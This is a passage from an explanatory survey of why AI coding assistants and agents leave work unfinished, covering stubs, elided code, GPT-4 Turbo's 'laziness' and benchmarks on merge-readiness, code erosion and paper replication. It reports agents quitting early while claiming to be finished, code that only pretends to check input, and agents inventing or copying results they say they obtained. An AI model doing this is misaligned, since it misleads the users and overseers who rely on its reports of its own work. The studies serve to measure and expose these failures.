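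The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code), and none was ready to merge into the project without more work.

| Problem | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
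| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

All four pull requests that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of these four, a third of the average time for the original tasks. The estimate for all 15 pull requests averaged 42 minutes each. These estimates are rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

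One task was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which the computer may store in several parts. The agent wrote code to check the inputs, find the breaks between characters and cut the string. It also added a special case for a string with zero characters, but the count it checks is always at least 1, so the special case can never run and a functional test cannot detect it.

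These results are consistent with training that rewards code only for passing tests, but they are not strong evidence that such training caused them, because METR did not compare the model with an earlier version that lacked that training. Missing documentation is also common in public code, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, so better instructions might have helped.

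For METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

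Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test score. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

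The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the original issue. Only the last is clearly unfinished work. Poor quality could mean the model left out something the project requires, but it could also mean the code was too long or in the wrong style.

METR made the comparison easier for the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common omission among the passing changes in the earlier study. But the models had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise a change after a review. METR does not claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks that better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems.

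### Code that has to grow

Tests at the end of a single task also miss problems that appear when someone extends the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent saw a new description of what the program should do and its own code from the previous stage, but not the tests or the earlier conversation.

In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, more complex searches, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that designs the first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it later.

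None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Because those tests include the ones from earlier stages, one early mistake can count against the model repeatedly. Without the earlier tests, it passed at 28.1% of the stages. It passed the tests of the main features, which the description states or shows, at 66.8% of the stages. Much of the missing work was therefore in error handling and in cases the model had to infer.

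Orlanski and colleagues also measured two aspects of code quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It gives each function f a weight of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10.

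| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' code | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 473 human-written Python projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the human projects. The comparison isn't exact, since the human projects solved different problems. But popular and little-known projects had similar scores, so the choice of well-maintained projects is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

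*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski's post about an earlier version of the benchmark, describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 that wrote a 65-line function to read numbers in a description of an electronic circuit. At the next stage, the code also had to handle unknown values. The agent copied nearly the whole function into a new 75-line one and never combined the two, even as the program grew to 5,204 lines.

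Orlanski concludes that the agents' only goal is to pass the next test. This is an interpretation, because the agents could not see the tests and were told only to solve the problem. Duplicated code also doesn't count as unfinished under the definition used for stubs and placeholders, since both functions have a working body. The agent did not reorganise the code to make the next change easier, and the tests at that stage did not check for this.

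Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other asked for a written plan before any code. The results for GPT 5.5 were:

| Prompt | Stages with all tests passed | Stages with main features passed | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Avoid the listed habits | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
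| Plan first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.25 | 0.29 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code tidier, but GPT 5.5 passed all the tests less often. Across the three models tested this way, the share of stages with all tests passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the list of habits and 3.6 with the plan. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, though it started out better.

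## Unfinished work from trained assistants and agents

Post-training rewards finished answers, so an assistant should leave fewer stubs than its base model, and some evidence suggests that it does. Aider, a terminal program for editing code with a language model, has a test of 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. Each prompt contains starter code with a stub to fill in, which a model that simply continued worksheets might well leave empty. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that GPT-4 Turbo typically left work undone on only two or three of the exercises.

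Codex, by contrast, wrote `pass` in 92.7% of its programs after an unrelated stub. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Exercism task is to complete the stub in the prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model than Codex. Still, a stub in the prompt did not stop GPT-4 Turbo from writing a body.

But the problem did not disappear. Tambon and colleagues surveyed 34 programmers and researchers, 31 of whom had used ChatGPT. The respondents reported seeing the ten types of bug, including incomplete code, in roughly the same proportions as the team had found in Codex and two other older models. This is weak evidence, since only 8.9% of the people invited took part and they answered from memory. A better clue is that the exercises GPT-4 Turbo left unfinished were the ones with the most code, and they involved reorganising existing code. The unfinished output that remained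 after post-training seems to have been mainly elision.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 Turbo

Users had complained for months that GPT-4 was getting worse in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes a growing number of complaints about bad or incomplete answers, especially code, after OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. It added that the differences could be subtle and affect only some prompts. CIO Dive quotes the company as saying that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process".

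If the model had not changed since 11 November, a model update cannot explain complaints that began in December. Some users may have been comparing GPT-4 Turbo with the older GPT-4. OpenAI's statement covered only the model, and a company can also change an assistant's behaviour through the instructions it places before each conversation.

Some users suggested that ChatGPT was imitating people who slow down before the winter holidays. This "winter break" hypothesis is a version of the imitation explanation in which the model uses the date in the prompt to predict what kind of text comes next. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested it by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request with a date in either May or December. The 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 December answers averaged 4,086, or 5% fewer. He reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so chance alone would very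 rarely produce such a gap.

The effect was small compared with the variation between answers. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If someone drew one answer from each month at random, the December answer would be shorter only about 59% of the time. A replication would need about 140 answers per month for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

Attempts to repeat the result produced conflicting findings. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023) reports that Ian Arawjo considered Lynch's test invalid and found no difference himself. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions a successful independent replication but calls the evidence inconclusive.

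Even if the effect was real, it doesn't explain the complaints well. Lynch measured length, and a program that is 5% shorter may still be complete. The complaints also started before December, and one of the versions of GPT-4 Turbo most prone to leaving work unfinished came out in April.

In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024).

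### A benchmark for lazy coding

Aider's developer built a separate test to provoke the behaviour and count it. A script searched nine popular Python projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) that could work just as well outside their class, and found 89. In each task, the model had to move one of these methods out of its class and update the calls to it. One task used the method `_set_csrf_cookie` from the class `CsrfViewMiddleware`.

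To pass, the edited file had to be valid Python and contain the new function. The function needed about as many syntax elements as the original method, and the class had to shrink by about the same amount. A model that moved the method's name but replaced its body with "…include original method body…" would fail. The test does not check whether the program still works, but it suits this question because the task is mostly cutting and pasting, which a model that can solve new programming problems should be able to do.

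The developer compared two ways for a model to write its edits. In Aider's older format, the model writes a block of existing text and a block to replace it with. The alternative was a *unified diff*, the format that the version-control program Git uses to show changes. It marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign:

```
-    print("Hello!")
+    print("Goodbye!")
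```

| Model | Edit format | Score | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Search and replace | 26% | not reported |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Unified diff | 59% | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Search and replace | 20% | 12 of 89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unified diff | 61% | 4 of 89 |

Fewer lazy comments can explain only part of GPT-4 Turbo's higher score. It passed about 36 more tasks with diffs than with the older format, but only eight fewer tasks had lazy comments. It failed about 71 tasks with the older format, and at most 12 of those contained such a comment. In the other failures, GPT-4 Turbo may have left out code without a comment marking the gap, or written edits that Aider could not apply. The developer had made Aider accept imperfect diffs, and without that tolerance, editing errors on the Exercism tasks were nine times as common.

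Aider's developer suggests that diffs help because a program usually reads them. On this view, GPT-4 Turbo writes code more rigorously because it behaves less as if it were talking to a person, who could understand an informal note such as "add logic here". The benchmark did not test this conjecture against other explanations.

An alternative explanation is that the model imitates its training text. Git generates diffs automatically from real files, so a line with a plus sign nearly always contains the actual code. People who post code on a forum often leave out parts that the reader already has. A request for a diff would therefore make the model continue a type of document in which omissions are rare. The developer chose the format partly because GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of it, but nobody seems to have counted omissions in public diffs and forum answers.

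Post-training could produce the same pattern. If human judges preferred chat replies that did not repeat long stretches of code, the model might have learned to omit code in conversation. That habit might carry over less to diffs, which look little like the replies they judged. Giving the base model the same tasks in both formats would help separate the two explanations. If it also omitted more code in the older format, the habit probably came from pretraining.

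Diffs also helped the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the weakness was not new in GPT-4 Turbo. About 28% of the files were too large for the older model to read, which limited its score to 72%. On the rest, it passed roughly 36% of the tasks with the older format and 82% with diffs. Both rates are higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, which would fit the users' complaints, but the files the older model could read were smaller and may have been easier.

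### Appeals, fixes and later versions

Many users tried to get complete code by appealing to the model's sympathy. Aider's developer tested a prompt that described the user as blind and without hands, offered a $2,000 tip, and mentioned a trauma caused by truncated code. The prompt lowered scores with both edit formats. But Semafor had reported that ChatGPT "definitely works better" when told that the user has no hands, so such appeals may be unreliable or help only on some tasks. Telling the model to be tireless and diligent helped much less than having it write its edits as diffs.

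In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would complete tasks such as code generation more thoroughly. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* tested this claim. The January version scored lower than the November one when both wrote their edits as diffs, Aider's best format, and the article's title reflects this result. With the older format, the January version scored higher than the November one, though still lower than either version did with diffs. OpenAI's fix therefore seems to have worked to some extent for people using the older format.

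The next version, from April 2024, scored only 34%. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo by a significant margin. The article does not give the edit format, but it was presumably diffs, since the November version had scored 20% without them. The April version solved 62% of the Exercism exercises, compared with 63–66% for the other GPT-4 models. Its ability to solve short problems had hardly changed, but it was much less likely to reproduce long code.

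If the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo share a base model, a sharp change like this suggests that post-training was the cause. But the April version also handled images, so its earlier training may have differed too.

Output limits are a weaker explanation, because a limit would not produce a tidy comment. Semafor raised the possibility that ChatGPT's laziness saved money, but there is no evidence that OpenAI caused it for that reason, and the company denied that it was intentional.

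### Elisions with a different assistant

In *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025), Monks, Harper and Heather used the free version of Perplexity, an AI search tool that can also write code, to recreate two published computer simulations, one of a critical care unit and one of stroke care. When they asked for changes, Perplexity often returned part of a class with comments such as "remaining functions go here".

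The team wrote that they could "only speculate" about the cause, and suggested that shorter output may cost the provider less. Their experience suggests that Perplexity could write the full code, because it did so when they added "Show all of the model code" or named the part they wanted. In other cases, they asked it to show only the functions it had changed. Omitting the rest is acceptable then, because the user knows what is missing and already has it.

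Models may also leave out code because people do so when sharing it. A comment like "original method code continues here" may be helpful in an email to a colleague. The training corpus, human judges and a provider's costs could all encourage this shortcut, and the team cannot tell from its observations which of these are responsible.

Other failures in the same project had a more obvious cause. The conversations about the stroke simulation grew longer than Perplexity could take into account, so it could no longer reproduce an entire class and made small errors towards the end of its replies. Starting a new conversation and pasting in the relevant code solved this. Monks and colleagues also noticed that Perplexity was slower on some afternoons and sometimes did not finish the code. They suspected heavy demand and tried again the next morning.

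The team eventually finished both simulations. The first versions had 262 and 436 lines of code, excluding comments and documentation, and passed 28 and 34 tests. The critical care simulation took 22 stages and 26 prompts, and the stroke simulation took 31 stages and 41 prompts. When one team member repeated the work, the new programs gave the same results. The assistant could write a much longer program in stages than it would write at once, but only because experienced modellers divided the work and checked each addition.

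### A template where the data should be

GPT-4 left placeholders before GPT-4 Turbo existed. In *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance* (Takagi, Yamauchi and Kumagai, 2023), the researchers gave GPT-4 a small research problem, that language models often add unnecessary words to their answers. They asked it to propose a solution, plan an experiment and write Python code to run it. In a separate prompt, they told it to complete the code and not to end with comments or placeholders.

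The researchers ran the process 50 times, using the version of GPT-4 available in September 2023. One of them judged that 24 of the programs were reasonable tests of the proposed solution. Some of the others (the paper does not report how many) contained little more than a placeholder such as "Add your questions here".

Takagi and colleagues say this happens because the GPT models were not designed to carry out tasks on their own, and suggest that fixing it may require changes to pretraining. This is close to the imitation explanation, but they did not test it. The missing content in their experiment was a set of test questions that the researchers had deliberately not provided. A programming tutorial would often leave that space for readers to fill with their own data, so GPT-4 could plausibly have learned to do the same from tutorials.

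GPT-4 can easily write a few questions such as "What is 1 + 1?", so inability is unlikely to be the main cause here. In a successful run that the paper describes in detail, it made up several questions, asked a language model to answer them with and without its proposed instruction, and compared the lengths of the answers. When it left the questions out, it may not have recognised that nobody else would supply them.

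### Stub rates in small code models

None of these reports gives a general rate of unfinished functions. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) measured the rate for four small instruction-following models: OpenCoder, DeepCoder and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop.

The team took 166 sections from eleven software requirements documents for programs including a password manager, a web shop and a police case-management system. For each section, a model planned up to five C++ functions, explained how it would implement each one, and then wrote the code. The team ran everything twice, once with a general prompt to write C++ and once with a prompt that asked for secure code.

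The models wrote 5,145 functions in total. Software classed a function as a stub if its body was empty, contained placeholder text such as "in a real implementation", or did something trivial such as printing a message or returning a constant.

| | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stubs, all four models | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Stubs, OpenCoder only | 40.9% | 49.2% |
| Functions with recognisable logic, all four models | 51% | 58% |

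The overall rate of 28% is approximate because the software's classification is imperfect. Two people read 100 functions without knowing how the software had classified them. They agreed with 65% and 82% of the stubs it had flagged, and found four and eight more that it had missed.

OpenCoder left more stubs than the four models did on average, even though its training text had gone through a placeholder filter. This fits poorly with a simple version of the imitation explanation, but the filter did not look for empty bodies, and the stubs in this experiment may also have a different cause.

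The requirements themselves are one possible cause. They describe what the program should do but often leave out its data types and how its parts fit together. The two Qwen models never defined shared types in their plans, and their functions then used undefined types such as `Voucher`. For the smaller model, this caused the first error in about 70% of the sections that failed to compile. Mahmud and colleagues suspect that a separate design step would reduce both stubs and undefined types, but did not test this.

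One function was supposed to check the HTML code of a website. The smaller Qwen model wrote that it would parse the code, look for harmful content, and use libraries such as libxml2. But the function's body contained only comments and `return true`, so it would report every page as valid. The prompt had forbidden `#include` lines, which C++ needs to load a library, so the model could not have carried out its plan. It could have written a simpler check or a note that the task was impossible under the rules.

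Explanations were often a poor guide to the code. Among functions that had a body and an explanation mentioning a check, the team's software found no check in half of those written under the secure prompt and two-thirds of those written under the general prompt. The software searched for common patterns, so it could have missed some real checks.

The team then tried two rounds of repair. When a function caused errors, the model received the compiler's error messages and tried again. If a function had no body, the model simply received the original request a second time. These results combine the two Qwen models and OpenCoder:

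| | General prompt, before | General prompt, after | Secure prompt, before | Secure prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that were stubs or missing | 28.1% | 16.5% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| Sections that compiled | 16.5% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Sections that compiled and had no stubs | 8.4% | 17.5% | 7.6% | 13.9% |

Repair removed about 40% of the stubs. For functions without a body, the request was the same as before, although the temperature was now slightly above zero. The models could therefore write something for many of the functions they had first left empty. The team did not test whether these functions worked correctly, and some of OpenCoder's new bodies broke files that had compiled before.

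DeepCoder, which the team reported separately, barely improved under the general prompt, going from two usable sections to five out of 166. Most of its sections had failed because of malformed output or grammatical errors in the code, which suggests limited ability more than a habit of leaving work unfinished.

These rates cannot be applied to large assistants, because the models in this study are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026 and had to go straight from a requirements document to code. The study still shows that training a model to follow instructions does not by itself eliminate stubs, and that asking for better code can change a model's explanations much more than the amount of work it completes.

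### Agents that stop early

An agent that works for hours can leave a task unfinished without writing any stubs if it decides too soon that it is done. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had a computer with one graphics processor and up to 12 hours per paper, but could end its run early.

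Of the six models tested, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made a second version of the agent software that had no option to end the run and whose prompts encouraged the model to work in small steps.

| Model | Score when it could stop | Score when it could not |
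|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

OpenAI's o1 nearly doubled its score, so it had been stopping before it reached the limit of its ability. Claude, which had rarely stopped early, did worse. The researchers think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have improved if they had removed the option to stop but kept the old prompts. Because they made both changes at once, the extra time may not explain all of o1's gain.

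More time had little further effect, and o1 scored 26.0% when given 36 hours. On a group of papers that people with doctoral training in machine learning also attempted, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and the people were ahead after a day. The agent wrote a lot of code quickly but did not work out how to improve it.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents reproducing astrophysics papers. Experts who read the records found that agents often submitted early because they wrongly believed the task was impossible or needed too much computing power. This was most noticeable with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Some agents simplified the main method even when they had been given a complete procedure, and the result can look finished to anyone who doesn't know the field.

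Agents were still stopping early in September 2026. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing one central result from each of 100 recent machine-learning papers, given any code and data released with the papers. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded. The failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average.

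For papers with the largest budget, 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor, the agents used about 6% of the time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Unused time does not prove that an agent gave up, because the budgets were mostly estimates and some may have been generous. But most of these attempts clearly did not fail for lack of computing power.

The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Stronger agents made the most frequent mistakes less often and got further before they stopped. When the agents had to train a model themselves, DeepSeek's agent reached at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers but fully reproduced only nine.

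Salunkhe and colleagues compare this with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs. In 97.4% of those runs, the agent submitted its work before using half its token budget, usually once the visible tests had passed. Stopping there is reasonable if the goal is to pass those tests. Agents in the merge-readiness studies similarly passed the tests but left out other things the project needed.

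Early stopping is more likely to come from post-training than directly from pretraining, because few documents in a corpus record someone working for 12 hours and deciding when to submit. A model trained mostly on short tasks may learn to submit after a short time, just as the models in *LongWriter* learned to stop at the length of their example answers. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the OpenAI models would fit this explanation, since each company trains its models differently, but none of these benchmarks tested it.

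### Finished work and false reports

Agents did complete some long tasks in the same studies. When all of a paper's code, data and trained models had been released, DeepSeek's agent reproduced 14 of 34 results. It had to install the software, fix errors and run the experiment without help. Salunkhe and colleagues add that recent models have almost solved CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that asks agents to rerun code already known to work. They also cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that researchers at those companies increasingly let agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust.

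That last decision is necessary because an agent's report may describe work it did not do. In *ReplicationBench*, some agents falsely claimed to have obtained results through procedures such as "visual inspection". In *RECLAIM*, another model checked each reported number against the records of the run, and gave a score of zero if the agent had copied it from the paper or typed it into the code as a constant. The model's verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded largely agreed with the human graders'.

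A false report is a kind of skeleton answer, and a model could learn its form from scientific abstracts in the corpus. A grader that reads only the final report could then reward the model for using that form. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a test of six systems that automatically carry out research and write it up. An automated reviewer accepted 10 of the systems' 45 manuscripts. When people reviewed those 10, 59% of their reviews identified fabricated or unsupported claims.
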